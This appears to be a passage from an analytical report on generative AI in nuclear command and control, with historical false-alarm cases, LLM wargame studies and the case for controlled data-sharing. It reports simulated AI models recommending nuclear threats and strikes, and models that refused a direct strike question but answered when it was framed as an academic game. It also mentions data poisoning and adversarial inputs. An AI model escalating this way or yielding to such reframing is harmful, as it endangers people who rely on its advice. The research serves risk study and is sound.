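Officials have expressed considerable interest in AI. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman, a senior planner for the Air Force's nuclear forces, said AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. He imagined it choosing the fastest and safest route for a launch order through a damaged network. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that the command was already developing AI-enabled tools to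 support decisions. A month later he gave examples of what he wanted, including faster work on intelligence products and on the status of his forces. He said the command did not have, and never would have, a machine like the one in the film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war by itself.

Very little of this is specifically about generative AI. Routing a message is a job for other kinds of software. A language model could summarise intelligence, but older machine-learning programs can sort images and flag changes in them. Officials usually say "AI" without specifying which kind they mean.

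The best evidence at the contract stage is a small US Space Force award, worth $1.54 million, announced by the Boston software company Jaxon (2025). The work includes bringing large language models safely into "missile warning mission environments", where operators would be able to search infrared satellite data by asking questions in ordinary language. Missile warning belongs to the first of the Pentagon's five NC3 functions, so the contract directly links generative AI to nuclear command. The award came through the final phase of a federal small-business programme, when agencies pay to develop or buy the results of earlier research. But the description of the work comes from the company, and the contract does not show that operators have used the product. Searching stored satellite data is also less risky than judging a launch as it happens.

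Other contracts are larger but less specific. Digital Watch's *Pentagon backs $10M deal with AI firm to integrate LLMs* reports an agreement with Ask Sage to bring language models to all US combatant commands. These include Strategic Command, whose staff probably have or will have access to such models for some purposes. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention plans to put commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified defence networks. It is plausible that a planner at Strategic Command could use a chatbot for ordinary staff work, some of which might contribute to a nuclear plan, but this is an inference from who would have access.

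Public accounts of tests mostly concern other commands. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes a four-day event in November 2025 at which more than 70 leaders tried AI tools on the command's yearly campaign plan. Four teams worked with three tools, switched tools after a day, and used a language model to combine their findings. Staff checked the tools' output, but the article does not report how many errors they found, which would be the most useful result for judging whether the tools were ready. The Pentagon has also paid for Thunderforge, a prototype planning system that includes a Microsoft language model. According to DefenseScoop, it was to go first to the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

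Strategic Command already uses AI. In June 2026 its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, gave a joint interview with General Randall Reed, the head of Transportation Command. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) reports that both commands were increasingly using AI and machine learning to speed up planning for routes and equipment management. The article does not specify whether any of this AI was generative. Correll discussed nuclear capabilities in the future tense, saying the command "will be very deliberate" about the technology it employs and will keep a human in the loop.

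The public record contains evidence of a contract to bring language models into missile warning, and of some operational use of AI, of an unstated kind, at Strategic Command. It neither establishes nor rules out that generative AI is in operational use in NC3. GovCIO's *Stratcom Commander* quotes Correll as saying that the United States was very good at developing new tools but had to work harder at turning demonstrations into capabilities that commanders depend on, which suggests that even he sees a wide gap between demonstration and use. Better evidence of operational use would be a published acceptance test, an operator training manual, or a budget entry that moves a named product from research into routine operations.

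### The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

These methods can be tested by comparing what outsiders concluded about some systems at the time with what governments later disclosed. The comparison can show what kinds of things outsiders tend to miss, but not how often they are wrong, because it leaves out cases where the relevant information is still secret.

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the President's emergency command plane took off, though the President was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and decided within minutes that the alarm was false. Simulated attack data from a test had reached the live warning system.

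The next alarm came early on 3 June 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon afterwards 220. Bomber crews started their engines, although NORAD's own screens showed no attack. The same thing happened on 6 June, after NORAD had kept the equipment running to find the fault. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a device that sent messages from NORAD to other command posts. The device constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had turned some of them into twos.

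Newspapers reported the alarms within days. Until then the public had heard only of isolated incidents, such as the night in 1960 when an American radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. Outsiders still had no idea how often officers had to assess doubtful signals, or how the computers had become so fragile.

Much of what open sources reveal came from Congress. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, covers the eighteen months from January 1979 to June 1980. In that period, officers held 3,703 routine conferences to assess sensor readings, about seven a day. They held another 147, about eight a month, because a reading might have meant a threat. Four events escalated to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior commanders and could lead to steps to protect the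 forces.

These counts leave out the harmless events that the system dismissed without a conference, so they do not give a false alarm rate. Many of the routine conferences also dealt with events that the sensors had correctly detected, such as missile tests and space launches. Even the four most serious cases differed in kind. One followed a Soviet training launch, and another began when a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

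The General Accounting Office (1981), the audit office of Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that NORAD had to use a standard model of computer that the Pentagon had chosen for many commands, and that it was poorly suited to handling warnings as they arrived. NORAD had also lacked a separate place to test software, so it ran tests on equipment connected to the live system. It built a test centre after the 1979 alarm.

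Part of this had been available beforehand. The same office had questioned NORAD's computer modernisation in a 1978 report, more than a year before the first of these alarms. An outsider who read the report could have known that the project was in trouble, but not that it would display a false attack on the Pentagon's screens.

The 1979 fault came from test data, and the 1980 fault came from a device that passed messages on. Neither was in the software that decided whether a sensor had seen a missile. Someone who tested only that software, with full access to its code, could have found no errors in it and missed both faults. The same would be true today of a test that covered only an AI model and left out the equipment around it.

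Later releases revealed officials' private opinions. In 2012 the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, posted a memo from Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading adviser on the Soviet Union. In the memo, written after the 1979 alarm, Shulman told the Secretary of State that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

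People still disagree about how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater thought the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised that the information from the machines was false. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, arguing in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that complex organisations cannot foresee every way their parts may interact, and that safety measures can themselves cause new accidents.

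Even some basic facts, such as the date of a false alarm, are uncertain. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning with news of 220 missiles and then of 2,200. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which points to the November 1979 alarm, but that alarm came later in the morning. The hour and the twos in the missile counts fit the June 1980 alarm better.

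### RYAN, the Soviet computer model

The Soviet Union had a computer program called RYAN (or VRYAN) for judging the danger of an American attack, and outsiders learned its details more than thirty years after it began to run. The name comes from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. It also covered a worldwide effort by the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, to collect signs that the West was preparing for war.

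The public learned about the human side first. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had secretly worked for Britain, escaped to the West in 1985 and described it in a 1990 book with the historian Christopher Andrew. KGB officers abroad had orders to report signs such as lights on late in government buildings and unusual blood drives. According to Gordievsky, many of them did not believe an attack was coming but still sent the alarming details Moscow had asked for.

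*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a report by outside advisers with access to secret intelligence, gives the fullest account of the computer. The US government declassified most of it in October 2015, after the National Security Archive had sought its release for more than a decade. The report describes a model, in use since 1979, that compared Soviet and American strength using about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. The model scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its operators thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. They considered it dangerously inferior below 40, and in 1984 the score was 45.

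RYAN was an early example of nuclear AI in the broad sense, since people had chosen its factors and weights and its results informed leaders about the risk of nuclear war. Nobody could check the weights against a real surprise nuclear attack, because none had happened, and some of the reports came from officers who knew what headquarters wanted to hear. Access to the code would have revealed the weights, but not whether a score of 45 meant that war was more likely.

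The disclosure also suggested that people with clearances who trusted a secret 1984 assessment might have been more confident than the evidence justified. In that assessment, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the agencies had been too sure of this and had given too little weight to evidence of real fear.

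Historians still disagree about whether the board was right. Much of the debate concerns Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that practised the release of nuclear weapons. The board believed that the exercise had seriously alarmed Moscow. Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used records from former Soviet-bloc countries to argue that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and that RYAN was less developed in 1983 than many accounts suggest. The released review still has redactions, and most of the Soviet files that might show how leaders used the scores remain closed, so the model's influence is far less well established than its existence.

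### Two cases in which outside researchers were right

Outside researchers have also found things that governments later confirmed. In the summer of 2021, analysts at the Middlebury Institute and the Federation of American Scientists used commercial satellite images to identify two large fields of missile silos under construction in western China. That November, the Pentagon confirmed in its report on the Chinese military that China was building at least three such fields. The researchers could not tell from the images how many of the silos would hold missiles.

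Silos are an easy case for open-source research because they are large, take months to build and lie in open desert. Perimetr, the Soviet retaliation system, is a closer parallel to nuclear AI. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer then at the Brookings Institution, described it in *The New York Times* in October 1993, drawing largely on interviews with Russian specialists. Neither government had publicly acknowledged it.

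Later evidence supported Blair's main claim. Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on Soviet command systems, published a detailed account in 2003. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimetr existed and was on duty. The popular idea of a fully automatic "doomsday machine", a phrase used in the headline of Blair's article, was less accurate. In Yarynich's account, a small crew in a protected bunker still had to act before the missiles would fly. Russia still keeps secret how the system works today and whether it has added any newer kind of AI to it.

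Blair learned about Perimetr from people who knew the system and were willing to talk in the years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when its secrecy was unusually weak. He could not have learned the system's rules from satellite photographs or budgets.

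## What experiments without access to the real systems can show

Researchers who cannot examine the software inside nuclear command can still test the commercial language models that governments are buying. They usually simulate a crisis by describing rival states, telling a model that it leads or advises one of them, and recording its choices. The models sometimes choose nuclear weapons, but how often varies greatly with the design of the experiment.

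### An early experiment with five models

For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues built a wargame, a simulated conflict with set rules, involving eight fictional countries. In each run, copies of a single model controlled all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, a country could take up to three actions from a list ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

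The researchers scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. No model's score fell significantly over the two weeks in any scenario, and some scores jumped by more than half in a single day. Four of the five models had been through safety training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, and they rarely launched nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did, and for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 such attacks made up about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of actions. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not had this training. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear attacks, and its reasoning once included "We have it! Let's use it."

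Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete. But the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base still suggests that training can greatly change how readily a model chooses nuclear weapons.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

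Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had thirty options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne ranked these on a numbered ladder but showed the models only the verbal descriptions. Nuclear moves had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which pushed the action one to three steps up the ladder, and the opponent did not know it was unintended.

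In 95 per cent of the games (20 of 21), at least one side reached or passed the step called "limited nuclear use". In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. All-out nuclear attacks happened three times. Gemini chose one of them, and accidents turned lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2 into the other two. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

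GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. In scenarios without a deadline, it reached limited nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. In scenarios with a deadline, it reached limited nuclear use in every game and won three-quarters of them. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may be dangerous in another. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines.

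The rules and briefings probably explain part of the escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Gemini's deliberate all-out attack came in a scenario whose briefing warned that the enemy might launch within hours and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Even the briefings without deadlines warned that backing down would lose allies or speed a country's decline. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) also noted that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne had not used the companies' top-tier models.

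The 95 per cent figure may also include games in which a side threatened cities but nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne's measure of nuclear use covers everything from "limited nuclear use" upwards, and two of the higher steps are threats against cities, not attacks. King's College London, Payne's university, said in its summary that the models had *threatened* nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios, which is a weaker claim than the paper's.

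In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) says that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all of his findings. He wanted to know why the models made their decisions as well as what they decided, and measuring a rate was not his main aim. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, which is useful for studying why they made their decisions, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

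### Why the models escalate

One possible cause is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the classic texts of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about de-escalation. A model trained on those texts would have many more examples of escalation to imitate. Rivera and colleagues proposed much the same explanation in 2024 as a hypothesis that still needed testing.

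Panda and Reddie also object to treating these games as wargames. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between language models produce data only about language models. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how presidents would behave, but it is a weaker objection to using them to study the risks of AI advisers, which requires data about models.

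League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the models set their own goals. The two sides avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

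They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their models could also write their own moves, while Payne's had to pick from a menu. Both explanations could be partly true, since a model might need an aggressive objective before the strategy texts in its training made much difference. A useful next experiment would vary the objective and the type of move separately, with many runs of each combination.

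The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models faced the last round of a contest in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the enemy could not retaliate. The earlier rounds were fixed, so only the language changed between versions. Jensen and colleagues, whose own study appears below, report that some models recommended a strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English.

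### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice through separate multiple-choice questions instead of a continuing game. The team was from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Its experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation in a crisis and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The scenarios used real countries, whereas earlier nuclear studies had used invented ones. Eight models answered 9,514 versions of the questions five times each, with the options in random order.

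In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM (both Chinese models). Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

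The models' answers depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited these policies. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

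The answers also varied from run to run. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked such a system only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. But consistency doesn't guarantee caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

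The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison. In an earlier US–China wargame without nuclear options, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts and found, in Jensen and colleagues' summary, that the models' responses could be more aggressive. The benchmark's fixed menu of answers is another limitation. When the benchmark team added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Some of the models' apparent reluctance to cooperate on arms control may therefore come from the lack of a suitable option.

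GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's tournament and the benchmark. It reached or passed limited nuclear use in 64 per cent of its tournament games, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers in the benchmark. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is a share of whole games and the second is a share of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in more than a quarter of games that long. The accidents, rules, briefings and opponents probably explain much of the rest. Someone who saw only one of these studies could badly misjudge how readily GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear use.

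### From an experiment to a system in service

External validity is the degree to which a result from a test setting holds for the real system and its real use. A language model on a classified military network could differ in at least five ways from the ones in these experiments:

- It could have different training. A supplier might tune a military version on doctrine or past exercises, or on secret data if the plan reported in March 2026 goes ahead. This could make it more cautious or less.
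- It could have different instructions. League and Dawson's game changed when Red received an objective. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* found that several models refused a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the researchers presented the decision as an academic game.
- It could receive classified sensor readings and intelligence reports instead of a few paragraphs of invented background. These might correct a mistaken assumption, or contain contradictions that the model handles badly.
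- It could have a much narrower task, such as summarising reports. A summary can mislead a commander by leaving out an analyst's doubts, which is a failure that none of these experiments measured.
- People would work around it. Officers might check its output against other sources and reject a bad recommendation, or they might trust it too much because they have little time.

Despite these differences, the experiments can show that a failure is possible, since a single example is enough, and they contain many. Language models can recommend nuclear threats and attacks, change their advice when someone repeats the question, and become more aggressive when the scenario changes. Anyone who plans to use one near nuclear decisions therefore has good reason to test the finished system for these problems.

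Payne's 95 per cent and the benchmark's 2 per cent are almost useless for estimating how often a planning tool at US Strategic Command would recommend a nuclear strike. Reassuring results are just as hard to apply to other settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, reached or passed that step in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament. Jensen and colleagues say that any model in use may behave differently with its own instructions, documents and tools, and needs its own independent evaluation.

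Matlin (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguishes a stress test from a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. He argues that wargames can expose failures but can't by themselves show that a system is safe enough to inform military planning. He warns in particular about games where a language model also decides what happens next, because whatever it writes becomes fact in the game. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in this role. They didn't expect the choice of model to affect their results much, but any slant in its descriptions would have reached every country in the game.

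### How often an alarm would be right

Early-warning software has the different task of deciding whether an event is an attack. Outside researchers have no copy of it to test, but they can calculate how much depends on its false alarm rate. The numbers in this calculation are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the events a system assesses is a real attack, and that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks. Out of 10 million events, 100 would be attacks, and the system would correctly report 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 events would be harmless, and the number of false alarms would depend on the false alarm rate:

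| False alarm rate (illustrative) | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 99 | about 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 99 | about 9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 99 | about 50% |

The general formula is:

*Share of alarms that are right = (A × D) / (A × D + (1 − A) × F)*

A is the share of events that are attacks, D is the share of attacks the system detects, and F is the false alarm rate. Raising D from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly change the result.

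A contractor could truthfully describe any of the three systems as about 99.9 per cent accurate or better. But in the first, 99 out of 100 alarms would be false, and in the third, about half would be. An outsider who does not know the false alarm rate cannot tell which of these systems a country has.

A second sensor can screen out most false alarms. Suppose the system with a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate must wait for confirmation from a radar, which wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms and correctly confirms 99 per cent of real attacks. About 100 false alarms and 98 correct ones would remain, so about half of the confirmed alarms would be right. This works only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. A single AI program that combined their data could introduce an error that affected both, so an outsider would also need to know which stage of the warning process uses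 AI.

Even an assumed rate of 1 attack in 100,000 events may be far too high. The United States held about seven routine conferences a day in 1979 and early 1980. At that pace, the assumption would mean about one nuclear attack every forty years. If the real rate were 1 in 10 million, only about 0.1 per cent of the alarms from the system with a 0.01 per cent false alarm rate would be correct.

### What a clean test record proves

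A developer might answer such worries by saying that a system has passed every test. Statisticians assess such a record with the "rule of three", which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on a system's failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent tests without a failure. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

The rule comes from the chance of passing *n* tests in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if a system fails each test with probability *p*. When *n* is large, this chance equals 0.05 if *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

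The rule gives only weak bounds for these experiments. In the study by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 launched no nuclear attacks in 30 runs, which is consistent with an attack in up to about 10 per cent of such runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in 76 escalation scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible crises, it might still do so in up to about 4 per cent of them. It gave many answers to each scenario, but those answers are related, so they can't all count as separate tests. Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario as their unit of analysis for the same reason.

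A developer would need about three million tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that a system fails no more than once in a million times. One failure would raise that number to about 4.7 million. At one test a minute, three million tests would take nearly six years. Computers can run simulations much faster, but the tests must also be independent and resemble real use. A million small variations on one simulated missile launch mostly show how the system handles that launch. After a significant update, some of the testing has to start again, because the new version may fail where the old one did not.

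### What real test records would add

Real records would help most with false alarms, because harmless events are plentiful. By the rule of three, about 30,000 representative harmless events without a false alarm would put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 0.01 per cent. If some of the events had caused false alarms, a reviewer could estimate the rate directly.

Someone with access to the secret recordings could also run the same events through an existing system and its AI replacement and compare their mistakes. The comparison would test Austin Long's view that the danger from AI false alarms is modest, and it would be a much better test than outsiders can make now. The circumstances of the mistakes would matter as much as their number. If most of the false alarms came from one satellite or one kind of weather, engineers might be able to fix the cause, and operators would know when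 to doubt an alarm.

For language models, the most useful records would be logs of what staff asked, what the model answered and what staff corrected. A reviewer could use them to measure how often summaries were wrong in real tasks and how often someone noticed. That would address several of the differences between the experiments and real use. But staff can't correct errors they miss, so the reviewer would also have to check a sample of the summaries against the original reports.

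Records could not show how well a warning system would detect a real nuclear attack. Missile tests and space launches show whether the sensors can detect a rocket, but an attacker might launch many missiles at once and try to blind or deceive the sensors. Tests could produce a figure like the 99 per cent detection rate in the calculation above, but no such figure has been checked against a real attack.

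The records also could not show how likely an attack is. There have been no nuclear missile attacks in about seventy years of nuclear missiles. If we treat each year as an independent test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4 per cent a year, so the record is consistent with both a negligible risk and a frightening one. The years were also not alike, since the danger was surely greater in some crises than in quiet periods. Payne adds that the long absence of nuclear war may be partly luck, since we can observe only the crises that ended without it.

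This uncertainty affects how likely any single alarm is to be real. If a crisis raised the illustrative share of real attacks from 1 in 100,000 events to 1 in 1,000, about half the alarms from a system with a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate would be real, instead of 1 per cent. The software and its test results would be the same, but leaders would have to decide for themselves how much the crisis had changed the odds of an attack.

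## The argument for controlled data-sharing and the reasons for secrecy

Controlled data-sharing means giving someone access to sensitive data under rules on who may use it, what they may ask and what they may publish. A reviewer might, for example, go through secret recordings from warning satellites, count the false alarms and publish only the total. The argument for doing this with nuclear AI needs four premises:

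1. Outside findings are weak partly because governments and companies hold back facts, and not only because there has been no nuclear war to learn from.
2. Outsiders have skills or independence that insiders lack.
3. Someone can receive some of the useful facts without helping an attacker.
4. The holder of the facts gains enough from sharing them to agree.

All four conditions have to hold for the same piece of data. Raw satellite recordings, for example, would be very useful to a researcher, but an attacker would want them too. A defence ministry's definition of "human control" would not help an attacker, but it would reveal little about how well any software works.

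### What outsiders could add

Much useful work on nuclear AI can be done without secret information. One of the main hopes for AI at the 2025 workshop was that it would give a president more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists noted that there are other ways to gain time, some perhaps less risky, and that researchers can compare them "outside the confines of classification". *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, published in *Texas National Security Review*, gives an example that anyone can work through with public facts. A country with missiles in silos may feel pressure to launch them on warning, before an attack destroys them. If it gave up those missiles, a false alarm would be less dangerous, whatever software had raised it.

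But choosing between the options often requires numbers. If an AI filter would cut serious false alarms from ten a year to one, officials might reasonably prefer it to a change in forces that would take decades. If it would cut them only to nine, they probably would not. Only someone with the test records can tell which figure is closer to the truth, so the premise about missing facts holds for false alarms, though not for how leaders would behave under attack. Researchers would make a stronger case for access if they first did the work that needs only public information, then asked only for facts that could change their conclusion.

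Some evidence suggests that independence matters. The General Accounting Office questioned NORAD's computers, and the President's advisory board criticized the 1984 intelligence assessment. Both had official access but did not run the work they were judging. The case for outsiders' skills is more mixed. People who build AI models know a lot about how those models fail, but many know little about nuclear operations, so a good review team would need both kinds of expert.

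An outside review could also do harm by giving false assurance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of the false alarm of November 1979, which came from training data meant to look exactly like a real attack. An AI program that judged attacks from sensor data alone would almost certainly have classified it as real, according to the article. A reviewer who had tested such a program could have truthfully reported that it recognised every simulated attack, but that same ability would have produced the wrong answer during the false alarm.

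Reviewers can limit this danger by choosing the sample of records themselves, naming the version of the software they tested and listing what they did not test. But a minister who wants to defend a system may quote the approval and leave out the list. Still, without a review, officials rely on the programme's own tests, which can also give false assurance. An outside approval is worth more if the reviewers were free to publish a refusal.

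### How a disclosed fact could help an attacker

An enemy who learns about a weakness can use it. If a warning program often mistook sunlight on high clouds for missiles, an attacker could launch when such conditions were likely and hope that operators would dismiss the alarm. AI adds other weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists notes that changes to an input too small for a person to notice can fool an AI system. Attackers can also corrupt the examples a model learns from (data poisoning), and this would be easier if they knew where the examples came from.

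Harmless facts can also combine into a secret. Suppose an agency reports that its six satellites produced 12 false alarms last year. A separate study, which left out one satellite for technical reasons, reports that the other five produced three. Anyone can subtract and find that the sixth satellite caused nine of the 12. Neither figure alone would have helped an attacker much. A reviewer who approves each release separately could miss this, so someone has to keep track of every earlier release.

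These dangers are real, but they vary from one disclosure to another. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson use the term "adaptation costs" for the harm a state suffers when others change their behaviour because of what it disclosed. One example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States published its evidence that Soviet missiles were in Cuba. The disclosure won a lot of support, but in 1963 the director of the CIA wrote that it had harmed American intelligence collection. Other disclosures do little harm because the rival already knows the fact, cannot do anything about it, or learns it too late. Disclosure of the faulty 46-cent chip behind the alarms of June 1980 is an example. Whoever decides on a release should therefore ask who would act differently because of it, in what way, and for how long.

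The remaining objection is that uncertainty deters attack, because an attacker who doesn't know how well a warning system works can't be sure of surprising its owner. A published detection rate might remove that doubt. This is a good reason to keep detection rates secret, but a weaker reason to withhold data on false alarms, since a state usually gains little when its enemy fears that a computer error could start a war. The economist Thomas Schelling might have disagreed in part, because he argued that leaders can use a shared risk of losing control as a threat, but a leader who does so faces the same risk.

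### Worst-case assumptions and needless secrets

Secrecy harms the state that keeps it, partly because rivals may imagine something worse than the truth. In *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda*, Korda accepts that details of how to build or get access to nuclear weapons should stay secret. But he argues that ambiguity about the size, location and purpose of arsenals leads to worst-case assumptions, which feed the arms race and make miscalculation more likely. He quotes Jon Wolfsthal as saying that a country with a reliable force that can survive an attack loses nothing by stating how many weapons it has. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) applies similar reasoning to nuclear AI, warning that states may assume their rivals have automated launches. Korda and Wolfsthal both work at FAS, so the three opinions are not independent.

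The history of Iraq supports the claim better. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s, although Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The disputed sites included his palaces and the offices of his security service, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, mostly on presumption, that the programmes continued, and they thought the lack of direct evidence was consistent with skilled concealment. The United States invaded the next year.

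More openness can also alarm a rival. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations of international rules can undermine those rules, partly because it sharpens other states' sense of threat. Disclosures about nuclear AI could have the same effect. If one revealed that a country's warning software raised false alarms every week, its neighbours would have more reason to worry. Disclosure reassures a rival only if the truth is better than what the rival feared. Wolfsthal's argument is also conditional, since it assumes a force that can survive an attack, and a country less sure of its forces has more to lose from disclosure.

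Evidence also suggests that governments classify too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of all classified information was over-classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Both figures are guesses by experienced people, and neither was about missile warning. A nuclear example came in 2006, when the National Security Archive reported that officials had blacked out the numbers of American missiles and bombers in old documents, even though the Secretary of Defense had publicly given Congress the same numbers in 1971.

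According to Coe and Vaynman, memoirs and Politburo records from the 1980s show that Soviet political leaders similarly came to think their own military resisted foreign inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

Still, a fact can be embarrassing and also need to be kept secret. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Given the evidence of over-classification, a government could probably release much more than it does safely, but that evidence does not show which files are safe, so someone still has to examine each kind.

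### A range that may be empty

Even when two rivals would both gain from openness, they may be unable to agree on how much. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, given how much arms races cost. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is keeping its word by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who look for banned weapons on a military base also learn how to attack the base.

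A workable agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspections must reveal enough that a state would expect to be caught if it cheated. They must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to abandon the agreement and use what it had learned to attack or build up its own forces. If τ is the chance that inspectors detect a violation in a given period, the two requirements together are:

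*lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ τ ≤ highest τ that is safe for the inspected state*

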